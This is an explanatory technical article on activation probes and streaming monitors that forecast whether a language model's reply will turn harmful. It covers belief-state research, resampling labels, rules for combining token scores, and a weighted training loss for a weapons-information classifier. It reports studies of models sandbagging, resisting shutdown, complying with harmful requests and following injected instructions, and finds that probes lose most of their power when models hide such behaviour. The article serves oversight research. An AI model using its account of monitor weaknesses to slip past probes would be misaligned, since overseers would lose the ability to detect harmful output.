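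In the other case, later words determine what the earlier ones mean. With random sampling, the phrase becomes part of a prevention leaflet only once the model has written the rest of the leaflet. The label is then a function of the whole text, $Y = g(x_{1:T})$, rather than a state at token $t$. An online monitor can at best predict the label by estimating $P(Y = 1 \mid x_{1:t})$.

The difference affects whether a better detector could have caught the problem earlier. A more capable detector might have found traces of the user's purpose in the prompt, but no detector can read a token that the software has not yet sampled. To find out whether later sampling matters, a developer can continue the same prefix several times, as in Qwen3Guard's labelling method, and check whether only some of the continuations are harmful.

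### Filtered beliefs in small transformers

If hidden states govern a text, the best prediction of the next token requires the filtered probabilities of those states, which the forward recursion computes. A model trained only to predict the next token might therefore learn to compute them in its activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They call the filtered distribution over hidden states a belief state.

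Their main test process, Mess3, has three hidden states and writes the letters A, B and C. The transition matrices give each state a probability of 0.9 of persisting and 0.05 of changing to each of the others. With probability 0.85, the process writes the letter that belongs to the state it arrives in. The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 64-number activations to predict the next letter, using a context of ten letters. They then calculated the exact belief $b$ for each input sequence and fitted a linear regression from the activation $a$:

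$$b \approx W a + c$$

Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal pattern in this triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from the last layer's activations, although the transformer was trained only on letters. When the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the examples, it also recovered the pattern on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression placed all points near the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of fitting many activation values to three probabilities.

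A second process writes two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Some of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The regression recovered the beliefs well from all layers together but not from any single layer, so a probe on one layer may miss part of what the model has inferred. Distances between beliefs in the activations closely followed the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed the differences in next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$).

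Mess3 also illustrates why the activations favour filtering over smoothing. If the first letter is A, the filtered probability of state A is 0.85. If B comes next, the smoothed probability that the process was in state A at the first letter falls to 0.59. The activation at the first letter cannot reflect this drop. The activation at the second letter could, but the model doesn't need it to, because the belief about the current state already contains all the information the past provides about the future. Next-token training thus rewards filtering and gives the model no direct reason to revise its estimates of earlier states. An analyst who wants smoothed estimates may have to combine activations from several positions, for example with a backward pass or a classifier that takes the whole transcript as input.

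### How attention approximates the recursion

The forward recursion needs the result for one token before it can start on the next, while attention combines contributions from all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), explains how a one-layer transformer gets around this on Mess3. After attention, but before the feed-forward network, the activations approximately follow

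$$r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left( \pi\, T^{|x_s}\, T^{\,t-s} - \pi \right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the long-run distribution of the hidden states, $T$ contains their transition probabilities, and $T^{|x_s}$ contains the transition probabilities given that the process emitted $x_s$. Each token adds a correction to $\pi$ as if it were the only token observed. Exact filtering instead multiplies the evidence from different tokens, so the effect of one token depends on the others.

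The corrections fade with distance. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $q$, a token's influence shrinks by a factor of $1 - 3q$ per step. At $q = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, and a token five places back has about 5% of its original influence. The trained models' attention weights decayed in this way. When $q$ is above one third, the factor is negative. A single attention head cannot reproduce this because its weights are never negative, so the models needed a second head in these cases, as the theory predicted.

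The feed-forward network then transformed the approximate pattern into one close to the exact beliefs. Probes placed before and after this network in the same layer can therefore give different estimates for the same text. The formula for the intermediate stage fitted best when the letters were moderately informative about the states, and the fit worsened gradually outside that range.

### From synthetic processes to large models

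Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. They point out that a belief about everything relevant in natural language would need more numbers than an activation has, so a large model would have to compress it. They did not test whether the transformer uses the beliefs it represents.

Models may partly solve the first problem by keeping a separate belief about each thing they track. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10, and training reduced the activations to about 10 dimensions. Separate beliefs lose no information if the processes are independent once the tokens are known. Otherwise they lose information about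 how the processes are related, yet the transformers still tended towards separate beliefs early in training.

A conversation is more like two processes that respond to each other. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) simulated such a pair and recovered the model's belief about each process from the activations, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. They also replaced one belief in the activations with the belief from another sequence. This moved the model's prediction about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, which is evidence that the model used the belief. The intervention did not work well for every process they tried.

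Two groups have looked for these beliefs in pretrained language models by giving them long sequences of letters generated by hidden Markov models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 40 processes. They probed only the last 5,000 letters of each 20,000-letter sequence, so that the models could first learn the process from the context. Probes at the best layer had an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, and changing the encoded belief shifted the models' predictions accordingly. They conclude that the models approximate optimal Bayesian prediction.

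Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They compared 12 models with standard algorithms on 75 processes and then probed Qwen3-1.7B. The exact belief was easy to read from its activations, but replacing the whole activation in the first few layers did not change the output as expected. In OLMo-2-1B the intervention failed completely, even though the probe fitted well. The algorithm that best explained the models' behaviour predicts from a short window of recent tokens, and Dai and colleagues reject the idea that the models carry out the full recursion.

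The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions do. For most processes, the predictions in the first study were about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last few letters, typically three to five for the main model. Its test for longer memory showed that the activations contained more information than a one-letter window would explain, but a four-letter window could also produce that result. Balcells and colleagues do find signs that the activations contain more predictive information than the output uses.

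For a monitor, whether a probe can read a belief matters more than whether the model uses it. A short window would still be a problem, because a clue from 200 tokens earlier might have little effect on the current estimate. But letter sequences are a poor guide to how long a model retains a clue in ordinary prose, where attention can draw on a relevant sentence from much earlier.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A version of Gemma-2 generated the text while its activations were pushed in one of eight directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A new model with 110 million parameters was then trained on the text alone. A probe on the new model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer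 given the whole process. The $R^2$ for the full belief was only 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of around the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions in the text, and only a small part from learning how they follow one another.

In ordinary text, no one knows the true hidden states or their transition probabilities, so there is no exact belief to compare with a probe's output. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes a search of Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that behave like a belief over three or more states. In five of 13 candidate groups, a mixture of the features predicted the next token better than the best single feature did on at least one of two tests. According to the reported values, this was true of none of three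 randomly assembled groups, although a table caption lists one as passing. The candidates seemed to concern properties such as grammatical person and sentence complexity. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it does not include a belief about harm. A developer can still use labelled replies to check whether about 21% of the tokens that a probe gives a 0.21 probability of harm are harmful. If so, the score is calibrated, but it may still leave out much of the evidence in the prefix.

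## Predicting what the model has not yet written

To stop a reply before any harm appears, a monitor has to predict whether later tokens will be harmful. A calibrated estimate of whether the current token is harmful is not enough. The accuracy of the prediction depends partly on how much the rest of the reply could still vary.

### What the prefix leaves open

The prefix nearly determines some facts about the rest of the text. Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they often keep checking a result that no longer changes. In an example from Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, Qwen3-32B checked its solution to a counting problem 13 times and got 16 each time. To find the step at which a model settles on its final answer, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the reasoning off after each step and samples an answer from that point. After the model has settled,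 one can predict its answer with near certainty.

Other facts can only be predicted as probabilities until the software samples more tokens. A reply that has reached the words "how to overdose" might have a 0.3 chance of continuing with harmful instructions. Unless the software uses greedy decoding, even someone who knew all the weights could calculate only this probability.

The model's weights do not determine even the probability of an event that depends on a user, a tool or another outside source. For example, whether the next message asks for a lethal dose depends on the user. A probe can only learn how often such messages followed similar conversations in its training data. If a service's users send them at a different rate, the forecast will be wrong even if the probe reads the model's activations perfectly.

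Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible forecast at token $t$ is

$$p_t = P(Y = 1 \mid x_{1:t}, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and the probability allows for any outside input. The expected squared error of this forecast is $p_t(1-p_t)$. That is about 0.02 when $p_t = 0.98$ and 0.21 when $p_t = 0.3$. A probe with a squared error of 0.21 on prefixes like "how to overdose" may therefore already be as good as any forecast can be.

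### Why a calibrated forecast has no expected drift

The best forecast changes as the model writes, but nobody can predict the direction of the change. Averaging over the possible next tokens $v$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}] = \sum_v P(x_{t+1} = v \mid x_{1:t})\, P(Y = 1 \mid x_{1:t}, v) = p_t$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Suppose the forecast is 0.3, and the next sentence will either raise it to 0.9, with probability 0.25, or lower it to 0.1, with probability 0.75. The average is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, so the forecast is certain to change, but its expected change is zero. If a monitor's scores rise on average across all replies, its initial scores are therefore too low.

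The average forecast does drift once replies are sorted by how they ended. In the example, the average after the next sentence is 0.70 among replies that turn out harmful and 0.13 among the rest. A graph that averages the two groups separately will therefore show the curves moving apart even for a perfect forecaster, so their separation doesn't show that the model made a decision at that point.

The martingale property also limits how much a forecast can move. If the outcome is known at the last token $T$, the expected squared changes add up to the initial uncertainty:

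$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\big] = p_0(1 - p_0) \le 0.25$$

For a forecast that starts at 0.3, the squared changes add up to 0.21 on average. The move to 0.9 or 0.1 accounts for an average of 0.12, which leaves 0.09 for the rest of the reply. These results hold only for a forecast that keeps using all the evidence so far. A probe that reads one activation at a time may lose a clue at one token and recover it at the next, so its scores can swing more widely even if each is calibrated on its own.

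### Intentions, cues and base rates

A probe's forecast may succeed for any of three reasons, which different comparisons can tell apart. The probe may only have learned the base rate, meaning how often the behaviour occurs in the data. It may detect a cue in the text, such as a request that usually leads to a refusal. Or it may detect something closer to an intention, which here means an internal state that helps cause the later behaviour and that the text does not already reveal.

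| Possible basis of the forecast | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Base rate | A constant forecast on the same data |
| Cue in the prompt | Different replies to the same prompt |
| Cue in the text so far | A text classifier given the same prefixes |
| State that drives the behaviour | Changing the state and observing what the model writes |

### Measuring the probability by resampling

A single reply either shows a behaviour or doesn't, so it is weak evidence of how probable the behaviour was at an earlier point. A prefix with a 30% chance of leading to harm gets the label "harmless" 70% of the time. Many such labels can still train a calibrated probe, but one label is a poor test of the probe's forecast for a single prefix. Ivanova and colleagues therefore recommend generating many continuations of the same prefix (resampling) and using the share that shows the behaviour to estimate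 its probability.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) predicted six behaviours in four open models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. They used multiple-choice questions to test for three of the behaviours, which were preferring a smaller immediate reward, seeking wealth and resisting shutdown. The other three were complying with a harmful request, following an instruction injected into the input, and siding with a user whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong.

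1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten responses.
2. They split each response into sentences, including the reasoning and the final answer.
3. After every sentence, they sampled ten new continuations to the end.
4. The share of continuations with the behaviour became the label for that prefix.

Between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset, produced both outcomes among the first ten responses. The true share of uncertain prompts is probably higher, because a model that complies with probability 0.95 will still comply in all ten responses about 60% of the time.

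Small differences in wording sometimes went with large differences in outcome. The DeepSeek model began one response to a harmful request with "Okay, so I need to" and another response to the same request with "Alright, so I need to". The estimated probability of complying was 70% after the first opening and 40% after the second.

With ten continuations, each of these estimates has a standard error of about 0.15:

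$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.14, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{10}} \approx 0.15$$

The difference of 0.30 then has a standard error of 0.21, so chance could easily explain it. The paper's appendix lists 30 continuations per prefix for the DeepSeek model, which would reduce the standard error to 0.12 and make the difference more convincing. Even then, the researchers chose this pair from many prefixes as an illustration, and a large gap is more likely to appear somewhere among that many.

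### Features that detect and features that predict

Kortukov and colleagues next trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from a middle-layer activation at the end of each sentence. They used 100 examples per dataset for training and another 100 for testing. The probes' accuracy at identifying the more likely outcome ranged from 64% to 91%, and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. The predicted probability was typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice questions and by 0.1 to 0.2 on the other behaviours. A larger, nonlinear probe was only slightly better.

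Noise in the labels accounts for some of the error. If the true probability of the behaviour is 0.5, the share of ten continuations that show it differs from 0.5 by 0.12 on average, so a perfect forecast would appear to be off by 0.12. If the true probability is 0.6, five or fewer of the ten continuations will show the behaviour 37% of the time, and the test would then count a correct forecast as wrong.

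Base rates make some of the accuracy figures less impressive. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of ordinary responses, so always predicting "no" would be right for most prefixes. The predicted probabilities are stronger evidence, because their errors were well below those of a forecast that always gives the dataset average.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second set of probes only on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour is already in the text. These probes did much worse than the first set at predicting the outcome from earlier reasoning. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning, and the two sets performed about equally on the final answers. Kortukov and colleagues call the features used by the first set prediction features and those used by the second detection features. A probe trained on finished harmful answers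 is therefore unlikely to give early warning.

The researchers also used the forecasts to control the models. At each step, the model generated ten candidate sentences, a nonlinear probe scored each one, and the software kept the sentence with the highest or lowest score. Keeping the highest-scoring sentences raised the DeepSeek model's rate of siding with the user from 69.7% to 93.9%, and keeping the lowest-scoring ones reduced it to 13.8%. For wealth seeking in gpt-oss-20b, keeping the lowest-scoring sentences reduced the rate only from 7.7% to 6.3%.

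The probe's predictions in this experiment are unlikely to depend only on a base rate or a cue in the prompt, because all ten candidates follow the same prompt and earlier text. The probe must respond to something in the new sentence. But a reader might find the same clue there, and the study did not compare the probes with a text classifier. Kortukov and colleagues describe prediction features as capturing the model's intentions. The results show that activations help to forecast behaviour, but not that they reveal a plan the written reasoning leaves out.

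### Probe trajectories during reasoning

A sequence of forecasts may contain more information than any single forecast. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) scored every token of the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final response would be harmful, or whether the answer to a math problem would be wrong. They did this in seven models from the DeepSeek-distilled Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families. They call the sequence of scores a probe trajectory.

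Their probe first transforms each activation into another vector $z_i$, then keeps the largest value seen so far in each dimension:

$$\bar z_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

A classifier turns $\bar z_t$ into a probability, and the full version combines the results from several layers. An online monitor can update the maximum $\bar z_t$ as the model writes. The final score can fall as well as rise because the classifier can give some dimensions negative weights.

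Averaged over the models and four kinds of training data, this method had an AUROC of 0.925 for predicting harmful responses in WildGuardTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. Averaging over tokens gave 0.913, but reading only the last token gave 0.720. The last-token score also changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so its squared changes average at least 0.07 and would add up to more than 0.25 in four steps. For a calibrated forecast that keeps all its evidence, the expected sum is at most 0.25. The last-token probe must therefore be miscalibrated, lose evidence between tokens, or both.

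The high AUROC may come largely from recognising harmful content. A version of the probe trained only to detect harmful concepts in existing text, without any responses from the model under study, reached 0.959 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.972 for a probe trained to predict that model's own behaviour. WildGuardTest includes both harmful and harmless requests, so recognising the harmful ones separates many of its cases. The compliance test used by Kortukov and colleagues contained only harmful requests, which may explain why detection features gave poor forecasts there.

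More direct evidence comes from replies whose reasoning looked safe but whose final response was harmful. The probes caught roughly 40% of these replies at a per-reply false-positive rate of 5%. In those cases, the activations contained evidence of harm that the reasoning did not show openly. That evidence could still have come from the prompt, because the probes also keep the strongest signals from there.

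The researchers also trained a second classifier on features of the whole trajectory, such as its slope, variability and final value. This helped most where the original probe was weak. In the 34 of 112 tests where the original probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the trajectory features raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. These features describe the scores over both the prompt and the reasoning, so some of the gain may not come from how the model's reasoning developed.

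The trajectory classifier came close to its best performance on math errors after about 5% of the reasoning tokens, but on harmful responses it improved gradually as the reasoning grew longer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that faulty mathematical reasoning becomes unstable almost at once. The classifier may also be detecting the difficulty of the problem, which the prompt reveals before any reasoning begins. Transfer between datasets was poor in one direction. On GSM8K, a classifier trained on MATH had an AUROC 0.187 lower than one trained on GSM8K, which suggests that it had learned at least some properties of the particular problems.

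### Signals before the first answer token

A probe can make a forecast as soon as the model has processed the prompt. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 trivia questions, and the probes predicted whether each answer would be wrong. Each probe read the activation either just before the first answer token (position 0) or at one of the next four positions.

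In the four models with more than a billion parameters, the AUROC at position 0 was between 0.60 and 0.66. In Pythia-1.4B it fell from 0.663 at position 0 to 0.580 at position 4. Roy and colleagues report p-values of 0.012 for this fall and 0.038 for a smaller one in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither result is significant after the Holm correction for seven tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be no more than $0.05/7 \approx 0.007$, although Roy and colleagues write that the Pythia result is. These probes read only one position at a time, but a monitor at position 4 could still use the activation from position 0, so the fall doesn't mean that evidence disappeared.

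The main experiment used greedy decoding, so the question and the model's weights determined the answer. The forecasts were therefore weak because the probes missed information that was already fixed, not because sampling was random. The probes may have detected the question's difficulty or subject, since models make more mistakes on obscure facts. Roy and colleagues did not test a classifier given only the question.

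Roy and colleagues compared the probes with the probability the model assigned to its own answer. In the larger models, this measure reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, higher than the best probe in each. It needs the complete answer, so they conclude that only activation probes can provide a warning before generation. However, the probability distribution over the first token is also available before the software draws that token. A monitor could use the highest probability in that distribution as a simpler early warning, and a fair test of position-0 probes would compare them with it.

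### Cues in the written text

Ivanova and colleagues gave the same kind of task to probes, text classifiers and language-model monitors, which had to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. They generated 50 continuations of each test prefix. They labelled the prefix "yes" if the end-of-reasoning marker appeared after 20 to 60 tokens in at least 45 continuations, and "no" if, in at least 45, it appeared after more than 200 tokens or not at all. They discarded all other prefixes, so the test covers only cases where the prefix nearly determines the outcome.

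Long reasoning is more likely to be near its end, so a probe could do well by estimating length. The researchers prevented this by balancing the two labels among prefixes of similar length. They also balanced the labels within each prompt. They chose prefixes that ended just before the model stated an answer, which made the negative examples look as if they might end soon.

All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on math puzzles, even when trained on other subjects. Monitors based on GPT-5.2 that read the reasoning scored no higher than 0.62, and in the test on a new subject they did worse than guessing. They predicted in most cases that the model would stop, but it did so in only half.

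A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the reasoning also far outperformed GPT-5.2, so the text contained useful cues that the language-model monitors did not use well. Outperforming a language model that has had no training on the task is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects information, such as an intention, that is absent from the text.

A second task was to predict whether Gemma 3 27B would use a command to delete itself in its next response, after a user had repeatedly called its answers wrong. The labels came from 30 new samples of that response. The user's messages followed a script, which avoided most of the uncertainty a real user would add. Here too, probes and word-frequency classifiers as a group did much better than the language-model monitors.

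*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests how much probes depend on such cues when detecting biased answers, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In the original tests, system prompts or written reasoning often revealed the behaviour. When the researchers removed these tokens from the probes' input, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale.

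They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the linear probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered test to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging, which is almost the same as guessing. Some of the fall could reflect other differences between the specially trained models and the original ones. Even so, the probes found little in the cases where reading activations should have the clearest advantage over reading text.

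### Paths the model does not take

If a model weighs several courses of action before answering, its activations might contain information about those it rejects. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for such information in Gemma-4-31B and separated three claims: that activations contain information about a possible future, that the model computes that future before choosing, and that the result influences its choice. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

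Each prompt described a small network of states that branched after an initial choice between A and B. The model had to choose the branch with the better reward. The probe's task was to identify a particular state on the branch the model would reject, from six candidates, using activations from just before the model answered. The main test used 293 pairs of related networks, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right on both. The probe succeeded in 2.0% of pairs, compared with about 2.8% for random guessing. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded in 19.5%.

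Other probes predicted the model's choice with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00. This is not very surprising, because the software determined the choice by comparing the model's scores for A and B at the same position the probes used. An activation can be recorded before the output but after the model has computed its answer.

Follow-up tests showed that the first probe could not reliably identify even states named in the prompt, so its failure revealed little about rejected paths. A better probe succeeded in 69% of pairs in the development data. But the task had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch, and a method that identified the chosen state and then picked the other succeeded in 82%. The better probe could therefore have worked by elimination, without reading anything specific to the rejected branch.

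Sion then built pairs of networks in which the chosen branch stayed the same, but two states on the rejected branch swapped roles. The activations for the candidate states were identical within each pair, so neither they nor the model's choice could reveal the answer. Accuracy was 0.521, compared with 0.5 for guessing ($p = 0.18$). The same method identified continuations of the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756, so it could read some information about later steps.

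The result covers one model, one artificial task and one type of probe, so it does not show that information about rejected paths is absent. It does make a successful forecast weaker evidence of deliberation, because the probes could predict how the chosen branch continued but detected no trace of the alternative.

### Features that a probe can read and features the model uses

A probe may find information in a model's activations that the model does not use to produce its answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B with instructions to answer factual statements incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into features. They then ranked the features by how closely each matched the weights of an existing truth probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's preference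 for "True" or "False".

Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing larger sets changed up to 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only ones changed 8.5%.

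In a sample of 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Accuracy did not improve, so although the features influenced the answers, removing them did not undo the effect of the instruction to deceive.

Roy and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour by adding the probe's direction to the activations at position 0, at six strengths in each of seven models. None of the wrong answers became correct. This is weaker evidence against a causal role for the direction than it seems, because changing a signal of uncertainty cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The intervention may have changed some answers without correcting them.

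A probe can make good forecasts from a feature that doesn't drive behaviour, just as a barometer can forecast rain. But if a new prompt style or further training weakens the link between the feature and the behaviour, the forecasts can fail even though the model behaves as before. Developers can check for this by resampling continuations from the updated model and comparing them with the probe's scores.

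## Turning token scores into an alarm

A probe that scores every token produces hundreds of numbers for a single reply, but a service needs one decision. The rule for combining these scores determines whether a short harmful passage stands out in a long text. Developers also have to train the probe so that its token scores work with the rule, often using only labels for whole transcripts.

### Rules for combining scores

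Let $s_t$ be the score at token $t$ and $n$ the length of the finished text. These are the most common rules:

| Rule | Combined score | What the software stores | Can a later token lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$ | Sum and token count | There is no score before the end |
| Running mean | $m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}(s_t - m_{t-1})$ | Latest mean and token count | Yes |
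| Maximum | $M_t = \max(M_{t-1}, s_t)$ | Highest score so far | No |
| Sliding-window mean | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}$ | Last $M$ scores | Yes |
| Exponential moving average | $e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\, e_{t-1}$ | Latest average | Yes |
| Softmax pooling | $\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_i/\phi} s_i \,\big/ \sum_{i \le t} e^{s_i/\phi}$ | Two running sums | Yes |
| Attention pooling | $\sum_{i \le t} e^{q \cdot h_i} (v \cdot h_i) \,\big/ \sum_{i \le t} e^{q \cdot h_i}$ | Two running sums | Yes |

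Every rule except the full mean can run online. Softmax pooling gives higher scores more weight, and its result moves from near the maximum to near the mean as the temperature $\phi$ rises. Attention pooling learns a vector $q$ that sets each token's weight and a vector $v$ that sets what the token contributes. Some probes use several such pairs, called heads, and add their results. CUSUM, a rule for detecting changes quickly, accumulates evidence until the total reaches a limit.

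The scores can be logits or the probabilities that $\sigma$ computes from them. The choice matters because averaging logits and then applying $\sigma$ gives a different result from averaging probabilities.

A falling score doesn't always reverse the verdict. If the software stops a reply the first time the combined score $A_t$ reaches the threshold $\tau$, the later tokens that might have lowered the score never appear. The monitor therefore stops the reply whenever

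$$\max_{t \le n} A_t \ge \tau$$

With the maximum rule, checking the score after each token gives the same decision as checking once at the end. With a running mean or attention pooling, a harmless reply can cross the threshold early, even if its final score would have been low. Developers who choose the threshold from final scores will then underestimate the false-alarm rate per transcript. A service that only pauses a reply can still release it if the score falls as more tokens arrive.

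### A short passage in a long reply

Suppose that 20 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token reply score 0.9 and the other 980 score 0.05. The full mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.9 + 980 \times 0.05}{1000} = 0.067$$

A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the passage. The running mean depends on where the passage is. If the passage comes first, the running mean is 0.9 after token 20 and falls below 0.5 at token 38. If it comes last, the running mean never exceeds 0.067.

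The maximum is 0.9 wherever the passage is, but one mistaken token score of 0.9 would give the same maximum. The mean over a window of 16 tokens is less sensitive to isolated errors. If the passage is in the middle of the reply, this mean crosses 0.5 at the ninth high score. An exponential moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$ crosses 0.5 at the second high score, because the latest four tokens carry 94% of its weight. A single score of 0.9 would raise it only to 0.475.

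The result of softmax pooling depends strongly on the temperature. In this example, pooling the logits at temperature 1 gives the 20 high-scoring tokens 78% of the total weight, and the pooled logit corresponds to a probability of 0.74. At temperature 5, the probability is 0.065, slightly below the full mean.

### Which rule works best

The best rule for combining token scores depends on how widely the evidence is spread across the text. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best for detecting high-stakes conversations, while using only the last token consistently worked poorly. They suggest that the stakes often depend on context across all of a conversation's tokens. On a set of medical transcripts, the maximum score and the highest 40-token rolling mean did nearly as well, perhaps because specific words made those cases high-stakes.

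Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found a different result for prompts that sought information about biological weapons. At Anthropic, they trained a probe on mean activations, then tested it both by averaging over the whole prompt and by taking the highest value of an exponential moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$. Averaging over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the protected model. The moving average did better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the protected model, but worse than one that used 9%.

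Since both versions had the same training, the improvement came from the aggregation rule. The researchers explain that dangerous content can be a very small part of a long prompt, so averaging the token scores hides it. Both studies tested on complete inputs and did not measure how early in a reply an alarm would go off.

### Why transcript-level labels distort token scores

As in the overdose example, copying each exchange's label onto all its tokens gives a shared prefix conflicting labels. If one of two such exchanges becomes harmful, a probe that scores their harmless prefix $p$ has a cross-entropy loss of

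$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

at each prefix token, summed over the two exchanges. The loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$.

The score of 0.5 correctly forecasts how these two exchanges end, but it is a wrong estimate of the harm already present. The forecast may also be wrong in deployment, because 0.5 reflects the mix of examples in the training data. If only one in 1,000 replies with this opening becomes harmful in deployment, 0.5 is far too high.

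Lowering the threshold to catch more harmful replies would stop both exchanges before any harm appears. Raising it would avoid this but could miss harmful passages with weaker scores. The training method therefore has to let the score stay low on the prefix even when the exchange's label is "harmful".

### The training loss in Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a probe that reads the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to detect attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

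1. At each token, the probe computes a logit $z_t$ from the activations of all layers.
2. During training, it averages the logits over the last 16 tokens:
$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$
3. It gives each position a weight that depends on this average, with temperature $\tau = 1$:
$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\bar z_j/\tau)}$$
4. It compares the score at every position with the label $y$ of the whole exchange, and adds up the weighted losses:
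$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big)$$
5. When the probe runs during generation, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average.

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no label. The sums start at token 16, so every position has a full window. For an exchange shorter than 16 tokens, the method averages the available tokens and makes a single prediction.

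The smoothing prevents one token with an unusually high logit from flagging the whole exchange, and the weights reduce the influence of the harmless prefix. Suppose an exchange has three positions with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3:

| Smoothed logit | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
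| 3 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Weighted total | | 0.06 | 3.04 |
| Total with equal weights | | 2.69 | 1.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights give a large loss because the probe scored the first two positions as harmless, and training would then push those scores up. Softmax gives these positions almost no weight, so the probe can score the prefix low and still fit the label. If the exchange is harmless, the false alarm at the third position dominates the softmax-weighted loss and adds about three times as much to it as it would with equal weights. This weighting suits a streaming monitor, since a single alarm blocks everything that follows.

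Weighting by the absolute value of the logit would instead focus training on the confident "harmless" scores before the harm begins. In the example, the first two positions would each get a weight of 0.42 and the third only 0.16.

Each position's weight depends only on how its logit compares with the others in the same exchange. If a harmful exchange has a logit of −4 at every position, all positions have equal weight and the loss is 4.02. The probe therefore can't keep its loss low by scoring a whole harmful exchange as harmless.

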